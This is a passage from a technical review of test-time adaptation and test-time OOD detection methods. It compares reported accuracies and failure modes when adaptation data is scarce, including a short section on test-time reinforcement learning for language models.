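SAR, a widely used successor to Tent, has three safeguards. It skips inputs whose entropy is above 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. It looks for parameters around which the entropy stays low, so that one bad step does less harm. It also restores saved weights if a running average of the entropy falls below 0.2, which suggests that the predictions have become too confident. With four classes, the entropy limit is 0.55. SAR would therefore skip the bus with 0.80 for lorry, whose entropy is 0.69, but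 it would still train on a bus with 0.97 for lorry and 0.01 for each other class, whose entropy is 0.17.

### Small batches and small adaptation sets

A small batch and a small adaptation set do different kinds of harm, though experiments often change both at once.

Small batches mainly disturb the normalisation. Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on ImageNet-C with different batch sizes. On ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, accuracy was stable down to batches of 32, then fell to 5.5% with batches of two and 0.14% with single images. Accuracy changed much less in networks with group or layer normalisation, which normalise each image by its own values. If noisy training steps had been the main problem, accuracy should have fallen sharply in those networks too.

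Batch size also sets the number of steps. A set of 6,400 pictures gives 100 steps in batches of 64 but 6,400 steps in batches of one. Single-image steps are noisier, and if the learning rate stays the same, their errors have more opportunities to build up. Reducing the learning rate helps with this, but it doesn't help an operator who has only 30 pictures.

A small adaptation set limits the total amount of evidence. With 30 pictures in a single batch, one pass gives only one training step. Repeated passes give more steps but no new pictures, so the network increasingly learns the peculiarities of those 30. Buffering and batch-independent normalisation can make good use of a long stream of pictures, but they can't make up for having only a few.

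### Accuracy by size of the adaptation set

Danilowski and colleagues designed BoTTA around a phone or security camera that collects some pictures, adapts when it has spare memory and power, and then uses the adapted model unchanged. They compared Tent, SAR, SHOT, NOTE (another method based on entropy) and T3A, which adjusts only the classifier. They ran each experiment five times and reported the median. The first tests used ResNet-26, a small convolutional network, on the Gaussian noise and fog images of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Without adaptation, the network correctly classified 26.9% of the noisy images and 60.6% of the foggy ones.

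SHOT was the best method at every size tested on this network. On noise, its accuracy over all 10,000 images was:

| Images used to adapt | None | 128 | 256 | 512 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 64 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| Accuracy | 26.9% | 37.1% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 73.7% |

The last three accuracies come from multiplying the source model's accuracy by the reported gains of 1.74, 2.25 and 2.74. The gain for 512 images is reported without naming the corruption, but it can't be fog, because 2.25 times the source model's 60.6% on fog is more than 100%. On fog, 8,192 images multiplied accuracy by 1.39, to about 84%. Tent and SAR did not improve accuracy on either corruption with up to 512 images, and Tent reached only about 46% on noise with 8,192. T3A never beat the source model.

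The paper is inconsistent about SHOT below 128 images. It states that accuracy doesn't improve with 64 images or fewer, but also that even one image improves on the source model. Both could be true if accuracy is slightly above the source model's with one image and stays flat up to 64. But the paper gives no number for either statement, and it concludes that no method brings a significant gain with a small adaptation set, so it would be unwise to count on the gain from one image.

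With 128 adaptation images, SHOT scored 45.31% on those same images and 37.05% on all 10,000. The first score is 58 correct answers out of 128, so it is noisy, with a standard error of about 4.3 points for one run and about 2.3 for the median of five independent runs. If each run drew different images, the gap of 8.3 points is still too large to be mostly chance. Training adjusts the network to the images it sees, and part of that adjustment doesn't carry over to others. An operator who checks the result by labelling the adaptation images will therefore overestimate accuracy on new ones.

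A small vision transformer, which started at about 68% on noise, behaved differently from ResNet-26. Tent reached 78.5% with 8,192 images, much better than on ResNet-26, but it brought no improvement until the set exceeded 4,096. SHOT lowered accuracy with 32 images or fewer, raised it to 80% with 4,096, and then dropped to 72% with 8,192. Its accuracy also fell over successive batches, whereas on ResNet-26 it rose. Danilowski and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Since more data also means more training steps, the later steps may have lowered accuracy in a way that a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would have prevented.

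Results were similar on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The source model was a ResNet-50 trained on the photographs. With 128 images, the largest gain was 1.17 times. SHOT eventually reached 2.05 times, and SAR never exceeded 1.06.

### Why BoTTA needs hundreds of images

The studies that re-estimate normalisation statistics found dozens of images to be enough, but they normalise test images with statistics from the current test data. BoTTA freezes the whole adapted model before testing, including its normalisation statistics, so the model does not recalculate them on each test batch. Danilowski and colleagues note that this makes their accuracies lower than those in other papers.

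Freezing need not do much harm if the stored statistics come entirely from the new images. But software usually updates them gradually, with each batch given a weight of a tenth by common default. The stored values would still be 81% training statistics after two batches, 43% after eight, and 3% after 32. If a method doesn't update them at all, the whole correction has to come from training γ and β. Either way, the number of batches matters, as well as the quality of each batch's estimate.

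The transformer has no stored statistics to freeze, yet adapting on small sets didn't help it either. This suggests a second reason, which is that small sets allow too few training steps. Sixty-four images are enough to estimate an average well, but they allow only one step of gradient descent. For the operator with 30 foggy pictures and a network with batch normalisation, re-estimating the normalisation statistics is the better first choice.

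### Missing classes and mixed shifts

Danilowski and colleagues also adapted ResNet-26 on noisy images from only some of the ten classes, using 960 images per class. Adapting with SHOT on two classes raised accuracy across all ten from 26.9% to 57.4%, and adapting on nine raised it to over 70%. On PACS, with 124 images per class, SHOT reached 46% accuracy with two classes and 68% with six.

Each added class also adds images, so these results mix the effects of class variety and number of images. In a rough comparison using the earlier results, SHOT did slightly better with 512 images from all ten classes (60.5%) than with 1,920 images from two (57.4%), so variety helped more than having over three times as many images.

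When SHOT adapted to only two classes, its gain was surprisingly larger on the eight classes it hadn't seen (2.2 times) than on the two it had (1.3 times). Danilowski and colleagues attribute this to the clustering step, but the choice of classes also affects such figures. The source model labelled far too many noisy images "frog", so it looked accurate whenever the test included frogs. The random choice of three classes included frogs in four of the five runs, which produced a spurious peak in accuracy.

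When an adaptation set mixed several corruptions, no method clearly improved on the source model, and SHOT often made it worse. This is probably because images of different classes with the same corruption can lie closer together than images of one class with different corruptions, so the clusters no longer match the classes. SHOT's accuracy was 39% when three corruptions affected every image at once, compared with 80% for one corruption. The images were also much harder to recognise, so this difference is weak evidence about adaptation alone.

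### Remedies for tiny batches

The simplest remedy is to store inputs until there are enough for a normal batch. Lim and colleagues recommend this for single-image streams. The device can still classify each image immediately with the current model and use the image for training later.

If there is no room for a buffer, the normalisation can use statistics from earlier batches. A plain moving average works for re-estimation but can sharply lower Tent's accuracy, which fell from 68.5% to 21.8% in tests by Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-100-C. Normalising with the current batch cancels some changes in the weights, and the gradient takes this into account, but normalising with old averages doesn't cancel them, so the weights can grow without limit.

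Their solution, batch renormalisation, keeps the batch statistics in the formula and adds a correction:

v* = ((v − μ_b)/σ_b) · r + d, with r = σ_b/σ_m and d = (μ_b − μ_m)/σ_m.

Here μ_b and σ_b come from the batch, and μ_m and σ_m are moving averages. Multiplying out gives (v − μ_m)/σ_m, the same value that the moving averages alone would give. But the method treats r and d as constants when it calculates the gradient, so the gradient still accounts for the batch normalisation. Accuracy was 68.8% with the images in random order. When images of the same class arrived together, it was 64.1%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary Tent and 53.5% without adaptation.

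Mounsaveng and colleagues found that batch renormalisation also prevented a complete collapse with single images, though networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable. Class weighting, like batch normalisation, fails at a batch size of one. Zhao and colleagues divide their class weights by the sum over the batch, so a single image always has a weight of 1 and the method reduces to Tent. Mounsaveng and colleagues therefore stored the weights of a few earlier images, which adds only a few numbers to memory. On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, a buffer of two raised accuracy from 23.9% to 38.9%, while a buffer of 16 gave 34.1%.

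They also compared class weights with SAR's selection of low-entropy inputs. Weighting was more accurate for small batches of more than one input, while selection was more robust when the order of the classes was very uneven. With few inputs, selection has the drawback of leaving even fewer for adaptation.

TACT, by Liu and colleagues, involves no training. It makes many altered copies of each image, for example with different colours, and finds the directions in which the features vary most between copies. On the assumption that these directions carry no information about the class, it removes them from the image's features and from the classifier's weights, and averages the altered weights over the stream. On ImageNet-R it scored 43.53% with a batch size of one and 43.59% with 64, compared with 41.83% without adaptation.

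Most of this gain comes from handling each image on its own. Removing the directions from the features alone, with no average over the stream, gave 43.2%. The extra information comes from the copies and from the operator's knowledge of which alterations leave the class unchanged. But TACT works best with at least 128 copies per image, which took 112 seconds on a set of 724 bird recordings, compared with about 8 seconds for T3A. The wrong alterations can also do harm. On tumour images, general-purpose alterations worked only if TACT kept the direction with the greatest variation, which may have carried information about the tumour.

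### Resets

A reset returns some or all of the weights to those of the source model, which removes useful adaptation along with accumulated errors. RDumb resets the model every 1,000 batches. Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of its resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average. After such a drop, the model needed 214 batches of 64 images, or about 13,700 images, to return to its earlier accuracy.

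Their own method, ASR, resets part of the model when its predictions become concentrated in unusually few classes. It averages the raw outputs over the batch, converts the result to probabilities p̂ and calculates Σ p̂_c ln p̂_c, which is higher when fewer classes dominate. If this value rises above its own running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger. Recovery after a harmful reset took 32 batches, or about 2,000 images.

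ASR works much less well with tiny batches. These are accuracies on an easier version of the changing ImageNet stream, where the unadapted network scored 33.9%:

| Batch size | 2 | 4 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID, no resets | 0.1% | 16.9% | 49.0% |
| ROID with RDumb | 5.9% | 17.9% | 48.8% |
| ROID with ASR | 6.5% | 25.6% | 50.5% |

Both ASR and RDumb add resets to an adaptation method called ROID. At batch sizes of two and four, every version was worse than no adaptation, so ASR's clear lead over RDumb at four is of no practical use. Resets undo earlier damage, but they don't improve the next estimate from two images. The check for when to reset also becomes less reliable, because two images can cover only a few of the 1,000 classes, so predictions are concentrated even in a model that is working properly.

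### Fixed targets from the classifier

OriTTA, the method of Hwang and colleagues, takes its training targets from the source model so that they can't drift with the stream. After choosing a central point ω from the classifier and one synthetic image per class, it gives each class c an ideal point,

μ_c = ω + s·v_c.

Here v_c is the direction in which the score of class c rises fastest relative to the average score, and s is a typical distance of the synthetic images from ω. Tent can always lower the entropy further by making the scores larger, whereas training towards a fixed point can stop when it reaches that point.

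For each new image, OriTTA finds the predicted class and checks whether the image's features lie inside a cone around that class's direction. It trains only on images whose features are inside the cone and among the closest fifth so far to the ideal point. One part of the loss moves the features towards the predicted class's direction, and another pulls them back if they are too far out. The predicted class can still be wrong, so OriTTA limits the feedback from errors but doesn't remove it.

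OriTTA keeps one image per class in memory. It starts with the synthetic images and replaces each with the latest real image that the network assigns to the same class with low entropy. At a batch size of one, it takes up to 20 of the stored images after every 30 images and pulls their features towards their ideal points. This limits the damage to classes that haven't appeared for a long time.

OriTTA also uses the memory to check for collapse. It classifies the stored images again and restores the source model if more than a quarter of them get the same label. Because the memory covers every class, a long series of lorries doesn't trigger a reset, as it could if the check used only recent predictions. When Hwang and colleagues replaced SAR's own check with this one, accuracy on a stream of 15 corruptions with the classes in blocks rose from 21.6% to 38.5%, and the number of resets fell from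 about 9,000 to three per run. SAR's own reset had been restoring weights saved at the start of the current corruption, and those weights were already damaged.

They then ran seven methods 100 times each on ImageNet-C fog, with a ResNet-50 that uses group normalisation and a different random order each time. A run counted as collapsed if its accuracy was below 5%:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Collapsed runs |
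|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5% | 0.1 | 100 |
| SAR | 33.2% | 2.2 | 0 |
| EATA | 46.2% | 2.1 | 0 |
| DeYO | 21.0% | 25.2 | 66 |
| SaTeen | 23.6% | 27.7 | 62 |
| ReCAP | 39.2% | 25.4 | 33 |
| OriTTA | 59.0% | 0.2 | 0 |

EATA is ETA with a penalty for forgetting, and DeYO, SaTeen and ReCAP are recent methods that also minimise entropy. Almost none of ReCAP's runs scored near its mean. A third of them collapsed, scoring below 5%, so the others averaged between 56% and 59%, nearly as good as OriTTA. At that rate, three runs of ReCAP would have a 30% chance of showing no collapse. None of OriTTA's 100 runs collapsed, but that is still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 3%.

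All these runs used a batch size of one, but each contained 50,000 images, with one update per image. Hwang and colleagues call this setting "episodic" because the model is reset for each corruption, not for each input. By the last image of a run, OriTTA had adapted to 49,999 others, so its results don't show how well it would work with only one image, or with 30.

The roadside camera would be a hard case. At most about six of 30 pictures would pass the selection, and the model would train on the memory only once. The cone also narrows as the number of classes falls. Its half-angle is about 74 degrees for the ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes but only 11 degrees for four, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes too narrow when there are few classes. The collapse check would also fail, because with four classes a healthy memory already has a quarter of its images under each label,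 so a single misclassified image would trigger a reset.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Language models can also train on their own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers each unlabelled question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then rewards every attempt that reached this answer, which makes such attempts more likely. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without the solutions. The tests included AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, and MATH-500, which has 500.

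With 64 attempts at each of 30 questions, a round of training uses 1,920 answers but still only 30 questions. More attempts make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, but they provide no evidence that this answer is right.

If a model answers a question correctly half the time, gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scatters the rest of its attempts among other answers, the vote picks the right answer about 82% of the time with 16 attempts and more than 95% of the time with 64. If the wrong answer has 50% of the attempts and the right one 30%, the vote is right about 18% of the time with 16 attempts and less than 5% with 64. Extra attempts therefore make the reward more accurate in the first case but less accurate in the second.

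Before training on the second question, three attempts in ten were correct, so anyone who could check answers could have found a correct one by trying several times. If training continues until the model always gives its majority answer, it will never answer that question correctly. Average accuracy can hide this loss. With equal numbers of the two kinds of question, it would rise from 40% to 50%, even though the model would no longer produce any correct answers to half the questions, which it had sometimes answered correctly before.

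The errors within a question aren't independent either. If the majority answer is wrong, all 64 rewards for that question are wrong, so the number of independent pseudo-labels is closer to 30 than to 1,920. More questions add new pseudo-labels and make it less likely that a few wrong majorities dominate the training, but they don't help if the model makes the same mistake on most of them.

Scoring the model on the questions it trained on has the same problem as scoring on BoTTA's 128 adaptation images, where accuracy was eight points higher than on the whole domain. An evaluator needs different questions with known answers to tell whether the model has become better at mathematics or only more consistent on the 30 problems it trained on.

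## Detectors that learn from the test inputs they score

The roadside camera will sometimes photograph a deer or a tractor, but the makers of an OOD detector usually have no such pictures. They build it from in-distribution (ID) data and choose a threshold that accepts, for example, 95% of ID inputs. The number of OOD inputs it also accepts depends on what those inputs look like, and the unlabelled test inputs contain information about this. A detector that has stored five pictures of deer can recognise a sixth more easily, but because the five are unlabelled, it has to rely on its own predictions of which pictures are OOD.

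### How far a few known OOD inputs go

In *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the idea with one number per input. ID values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. A detector built from ID data alone flags values above 1.96, the usual 95% limit. That limit is almost at the centre of the OOD distribution, so the detector accepts 47% of OOD inputs. With the threshold lowered to 1.35, it classifies 91% of ID inputs and 90% of OOD inputs correctly.

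The paper reports that the new threshold lowers ID accuracy by 4 points, from 95% to 91%. However, the 95% figure includes errors in both tails of the ID distribution, while the 91% figure includes only those in the upper tail. If only upper-tail errors are counted in both cases, ID accuracy falls by 6.4 points, from 97.5% to 91.1%. Whether the new threshold is worth using depends on how common OOD inputs are. If they make up 1% of the stream, it catches about four more of them per 1,000 inputs and flags about 63 more ID inputs by mistake.

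Zhang and colleagues examined how many OOD inputs such an adjustment needs. They gave the detector 5,000 ID values and a varying number of known OOD values, then tested it on 5,000 new OOD values, and repeated this 20 times. Even a few known OOD values sharply reduced the false positive rate.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the detector knows both standard deviations and the ID mean, and only has to estimate the OOD mean. The threshold at which the two error rates are equal is then two thirds of the OOD mean, or 1.33, close to the paper's 1.35. Estimated from m known OOD inputs, it has a standard error of 0.33/√m. Averaged over that chance error, the results are:

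| Known OOD inputs | OOD inputs accepted | ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 1.96) | 46.8% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16 | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Unlimited | 9.1% | 9.1% |

A single known OOD input provides most of the benefit, because even a rough idea of where OOD inputs lie is much better than none.

In use, though, the detector has only its own flags to indicate which inputs are OOD. The OOD values above 1.96 average 2.37, compared with 2 for all OOD values, so a threshold based on them would be 1.58, and the detector would still accept 20% of OOD inputs. Some ID inputs are flagged too. If a tenth of the stream is OOD, 30 inputs yield about two flagged ones, and 30% of flagged inputs are ID. If only 1% of the stream is OOD, 82% of flagged inputs are ID. The ID values above 1.96 average 2.34, so the threshold would drop to 1.56 even if no OOD input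 ever arrived.

### A memory of flagged inputs

The full method, AdaODD, stores features and never retrains the network. For each input it does the following:

1. Find the k stored features nearest to the input's own. At the start, the memory holds only training features.
2. Multiply each distance by a weight, which is 1 for training features. The score is minus the average.
3. Accept the input if the score is above a threshold λ that accepts 95% of ID validation inputs.
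4. If the score is clearly below the threshold, store the input with a larger weight κ. If it is clearly above, store it with a weight of 1.

Without the weight κ, the detector could accept an OOD input because it is close to an earlier OOD input. For example, with k = 1 and a threshold of −1, an input at (2, 2) whose nearest stored point is a training example at (1, 1) scores −1.41, so the detector flags it. If the memory also holds a flagged input at (2.5, 2.5), the nearest distance shrinks to 0.71. With κ = 1, the score would rise to −0.71 and the detector would accept the input. With κ = 5, the score falls to −3.5 and the detector still flags it.

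On ImageNet with four OOD datasets, AdaODD had an average FPR95 of 16%, compared with 54% for the same nearest-neighbour score without updates. That result came from storing every flagged input. Storing only inputs that scored at least 10% or 20% below the threshold raised FPR95 to 30% and 38%.

Every input in the main test stream was OOD, so a detector that flagged more and more inputs would also have done well. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran ID images through the adapted detector afterwards, and it accepted 93.1% of them. The 16% false positive rate was measured at about 93% acceptance of ID images, which makes the method look slightly better than it should against rivals measured at 95%. In a fairer test on CIFAR-10, they shuffled ID images into the stream, and the false positive rates hardly changed.

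More OOD inputs helped, even from other sources. The false positive rate on texture images was 15.8% when they arrived alone and 3.8% when they arrived after three other OOD datasets.

The researchers also tried a score that compares an input's distance to known OOD features with its distance to ID features. When they supplied a tenth of the test set as known OOD examples, the average AUROC was 0.998. When the method started with no examples and had to collect its own, the AUROC was 0.018. The scores were therefore almost perfectly reversed, which points to a systematic fault in how the method used its own examples. The researchers blame the empty memory at the start and mistakes among the stored inputs, but noise alone would bring the AUROC towards 0.5.

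### Regressing the scores on the features

The linear method of Fan and colleagues doesn't require deciding which inputs are OOD. It starts from an ordinary detector score, such as the maximum softmax probability, and assumes that the true score is roughly a weighted sum of the network's features. It fits the weights by regression. If a picture of a deer gets a confident prediction but other pictures with similar features score low, the regression lowers the deer picture's score.

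Let Z be a table with one row of d features for each of the n test inputs, and let ŝ be the list of their original scores. The method finds the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between Zβ and ŝ,

β̂ = (ZᵀZ)⁺Zᵀŝ,

where ⁺ is a generalised inverse. The fitted values Zβ̂ become the new scores.

With too few inputs, the fitted values equal the original scores. For example, if two pictures have the features (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the scores 0.9 and 0.4, the weights 0.9 and −0.5 reproduce both scores exactly. If a third picture has the features (1, 2) and a score of 0.5, no two weights match all three scores. The best fit gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which swaps the order of the second and third pictures.

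In general, n inputs with d features each can be fitted exactly whenever n is at most d, unless the features of some inputs are combinations of those of other inputs. Fan and colleagues used a network with 128 features and five ID images for every OOD image, so the method could have no effect on test sets of up to about 128 images (107 ID and 21 OOD). Just above that size, the AUROC could fall below its starting value. The method helped consistently only with more than 500 ID images, or about 600 images in all.

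The paper doesn't explain the fall, but the algebra of least squares suggests a reason. Call the part of a score that no weighted sum of the features can predict its leftover, and let σ² be its variance. On average, a fitted score keeps a fraction d/n of the input's own leftover. It also picks up a mixture of the other inputs' leftovers, with a variance of about σ²(d/n)(1 − d/n). For 128 features this gives:

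| Inputs | Own leftover kept | Variance from other inputs' leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100% | 0 |
| 256 | 50% | 0.25σ² |
| 600 | 21% | 0.17σ² |
| 12,000 | 1% | 0.01σ² |

A detector's score isn't exactly linear in the features, so the residuals from the regression can contain useful information. With a few hundred inputs, the regression removes much of that information and adds noise from other inputs, while the gain from averaging is still small. If the residuals were pure noise, the regression could only help, because it would reduce the total noise variance to σ²d/n.

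With the full test sets of 10,000 ID and 2,000 OOD images, the method raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 from 0.909 to 0.970. It still lowered the AUROC of the ODIN score from 0.910 to 0.861, perhaps because more of that score's useful information was nonlinear. With 5,000 images in total, the method helped even when only 20% to 40% were ID, but hurt when the share was lower.

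An online version keeps running totals of ZᵀZ and Zᵀŝ, so it can score each batch using all the batches so far. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.961 with batches of 32 and 0.965 with batches of 1,024. This doesn't show that 32 images are enough, because later batches are scored using the earlier ones too. The first four batches of 32 contain only 128 images, so their scores stay as they were, but those images are about 1% of the stream and barely affect the average.

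The method does nothing for the operator with 30 pictures unless the network has fewer than 30 features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and would need nearly 10,000 pictures to match the experiment's ratio of inputs to features. Reducing the features to three or four combinations before the regression would allow a fit to 30 pictures, but it would help only if those combinations still separated vehicles from everything else.

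### Ranking answers by how stable they are

Few inputs can do more harm when the correction has many adjustable weights and nothing like an exact fit keeps the old scores in place. StaR-TTA, the method of Ren and colleagues for estimating whether a language model's answer is right, is an example. Its developers first train the confidence estimator on answers labelled right or wrong, which come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The adaptation step uses no labels. It relies instead on a stability value for each question, which averages four numbers:

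- the share of five newly sampled answers that match the original answer;
- how concentrated the five are on a few answers;
- the gap in frequency between the two most common answers;
- how closely the answers agree with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

The method then takes pairs of questions whose stability differs by more than a set margin. For a pair with stabilities qᵢ > qⱼ and corrected confidence scores sᵢ and sⱼ, it computes a target t = σ((qᵢ − qⱼ)/T), where T is a constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The pairwise ranking loss is

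−t ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) − (1 − t) ln(1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

The first term of the loss is smallest when σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) equals the target t. If t is 0.9 and the two scores are 0.2 and 0.7, this term pushes the first score up and the second down until the first exceeds the second by 2.2. A second term penalises changes to the original scores.

The number of pairs grows quickly, from one with two questions to as many as 28 with eight and 2,016 with 64. The pairs overlap, so they are far from independent. For example, all the differences among 64 scores can be calculated from 63 of those differences.

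The correction learned from these pairs has 288 weights. With one pair, it learns only how two particular questions differ, which may have little to do with whether the answers are right. The training probably makes this worse. It takes 20 steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can move by about 0.03 per step. This would help explain why adapting on two questions lowered the average AUROC from 0.7035 to 0.6306.

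The recovery from two questions to eight is large, but the gains after that are hard to tell from noise. The average AUROC was 0.7089 with eight questions, 0.7072 with 12, 0.7056 with 16 and 0.7155 with 64. Between 8 and 64 questions, it rose by 0.031 on HotpotQA and fell by 0.020 on PopQA. The fall on PopQA is hard to explain by noise in the test set, which has the same 11,712 questions at every adaptation size. It more likely depends on which questions the method adapted on. Ren and colleagues report one AUROC per size, with no spread over different selections of questions, so the average gain of 0.0066 from 8 to 64 questions could easily be chance.

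The gain over no adaptation has a different weakness. About nine tenths of the average improvement with 64 questions comes from MuSiQue, where the AUROC rose by 0.044. MuSiQue is the smallest test set, with 1,755 questions. If roughly 15% of the answers are right, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. Both AUROCs are computed on the same questions, so much of that error cancels in their difference, and the improvement is probably real. On the other three datasets, the AUROC changed by 0.004, 0.001 and −0.0004, too little to show a benefit.

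### Learned negative labels

A vision-language model has one network for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar features. A detector can use such a model by comparing each picture with the names of the known classes and with negative labels, which are words for other things. If v is the picture's feature list and t that of a label, the score is

S = P/(P + N),

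where P is the sum of exp(v·t/τ) over the class names, N is the same sum over the negative labels, and τ is a constant. A picture of a deer scores low if one of the negative labels fits it well. With the usual τ of 0.01, a label whose similarity is higher by 0.05 counts about 150 times as much, so a single good match can decide the score.

*TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds negative labels during use. When a picture scores below 0.3, the method learns a text feature that matches the picture but stays away from the average features of the known classes. It stores up to 2,000 of these learned labels alongside 2,000 fixed ones. On ImageNet with four OOD datasets, its average FPR95 was 6.7%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

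As the bank grows, every new label increases N and so lowers the score of every picture. Suppose P is 1 and each negative label adds 0.0001 to N. The same picture then scores 0.83 with 2,000 labels and 0.71 with 4,000, so a threshold chosen at the start would reject more and more ID pictures. TINS avoids this by splitting the negative labels into groups, using the average in each group instead of the sum, and averaging the groups' scores. Without its safeguards, TINS had an FPR95 of 44%, and this change alone lowered it to 24%.

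Yang and colleagues found that performance was stable across batch sizes and that a larger bank soon stopped helping. The stability is unsurprising because the bank carries over from one batch to the next, so TINS, like the online regression, can use small batches when they are part of a long stream. The second finding is more encouraging for an operator with few inputs. If one learned label for deer is enough to detect most later deer, the bank needs only about one label for each kind of object. But the tests used thousands of pictures. In a set of 30, a kind of object might appear only once, and a label learned from it would then have no later examples to help detect.

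TINS also has a buffer for labels that no longer fit in the bank. When the buffer is full, the method returns some of them to the bank, where they replace others at random. The buffer made no difference when the OOD pictures came from one dataset (FPR95 was 6.7% with and without it), but it cut the average FPR95 from 14.1% to 9.6% when four datasets followed one another. Without the buffer, labels learned from early pictures can fill the bank and keep out labels for new kinds of object.

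TINS also does worse when OOD inputs are rare. In tests with 10,000 OOD pictures and a varying number of ID pictures, its FPR95 was 2.5% with equal numbers, 3.5% with ten ID pictures per OOD picture, and 12.2% with fifty. Every difficult ID picture that scores below 0.3 can add a misleading label. If 1% of ID pictures score that low, there are 100 candidates in the balanced stream but 5,000 in the 50-to-1 stream. The method also rescores each picture after adding the label learned from it, which tends to reinforce a mistaken judgement that the picture is OOD.

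### Adapting the classifier when some inputs are OOD

In open-set test-time adaptation, the stream mixes shifted in-distribution inputs, which the system has to classify, with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which it has to reject. In images of a foggy road, for example, the fog is the shift and an occasional deer is the OOD input. Most adaptation methods also learn from the OOD inputs they should reject.

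Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, varied the OOD share of each batch. They used ImageNet-C in batches of 64, with corrupted pictures of unknown objects as the OOD inputs. OSTTA skips inputs on which the model becomes less confident after an update. UniEnt lowers the entropy of inputs it takes to be ID and raises the entropy of the rest. These are the results for the same ResNet-50, with the OOD share at 25%, 50% and 75%:

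| Method | Accuracy on ID images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% throughout | 0.435 throughout |
| Tent | 7.2%, 5.6%, 4.0% | 0.452, 0.427, 0.392 |
| SAR | 29.6%, 26.3%, 18.4% | 0.414, 0.410, 0.438 |
| OSTTA | 40.1%, 38.3%, 35.0% | 0.438, 0.430, 0.419 |
| UniEnt | 36.7%, 35.5%, 32.4% | 0.472, 0.501, 0.536 |

Accuracy fell for every adaptation method as the OOD share rose. According to the paper's text, detection also got worse, but UniEnt's AUROC went up. This makes sense because UniEnt trains on the OOD inputs it finds, and a higher share gives it more of them. However, all the AUROCs are close to or below 0.5, so none of these detectors would be useful on such pictures.

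The researchers also tested ID and OOD images in separate batches, with one, two or three OOD batches after each ID batch. They conclude that the methods are much less sensitive to separate OOD batches than to mixed batches. But when the overall share of OOD images was equal, UniEnt and OSTTA each had nearly the same results with separate and mixed batches. As that share rose from 50% (one OOD batch per ID batch) to 75% (three), UniEnt's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5% with separate batches and from 35.5% to 32.4% with mixed ones. For these two methods, the total amount of OOD data seems to matter more than whether it shares a batch with ID data.

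### The trade-off between classifying and detecting

Adaptation can improve classification while worsening OOD detection. On CIFAR-10-C, with corrupted house numbers as the OOD inputs, Li and Shelhamer found that Tent raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.3% but lowered the detection AUROC from 0.779 to 0.700.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. The raw output for a class is the length of the class's weight vector times the length of the input's feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Tent lowers entropy without changing the final layer's weights, and the easy way to do that is to lengthen the feature vector. If the raw outputs are 2, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 67%. Doubling the feature vector's length without changing its direction makes the outputs 4, 2 and 0 and raises the highest probability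 to 87%. The feature vectors of OOD inputs get longer too, so the model becomes more confident about deer as well as lorries.

Their comparison suggests that the harm comes from minimising entropy and not from adaptation in general:

| Method | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy, AUROC | ImageNet-C: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.3%, 0.606 | 28.2%, 0.496 |
| Re-estimated feature averages and variances | 57.2%, 0.725 | 43.6%, 0.559 |
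| Tent | 54.7%, 0.650 | 45.8%, 0.513 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 59.1%, 0.893 | 47.5%, 0.563 |
| Tent with ROSETTA | 59.4%, 0.915 | 48.0%, 0.574 |

Re-estimation improved both accuracy and detection, even with OOD inputs in the batches. Adding entropy minimisation then lowered the AUROC on both datasets.

UniEnt counteracts this by raising the entropy of suspected OOD inputs, but it has to estimate which inputs are OOD. Zhao and colleagues found that even the best entropy threshold, chosen using the true labels, correctly identified only 76% of inputs as ID or OOD on CIFAR-10-C and 67% on ImageNet-C. Each mistake makes the network less certain about an ID input or more certain about an OOD one.

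Their own method, ROSETTA, turns the features of suspected ID inputs towards the average direction of their predicted class and shortens the features of suspected OOD inputs. It gave the best results in the table but didn't remove the trade-off. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the shortening raised the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.938 but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%.

A device with room for two models can classify with the adapted model and detect with the source model, which avoids the damage that Tent does to detection. In the CIFAR-10-C test with house numbers, this would have combined Tent's accuracy of 85.3% with the source model's AUROC of 0.779.

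Rejecting inputs also loses some ID images that the model would have classified correctly, and no adaptation method prevents this. In that test, UniEnt classified 84.7% of the ID images correctly when it rejected almost nothing. At the threshold with the best average of ID and OOD accuracy, it rejected 90% of the OOD images but accepted and correctly classified only 65% of the ID images.

### Chance variation in the OOD share of a batch

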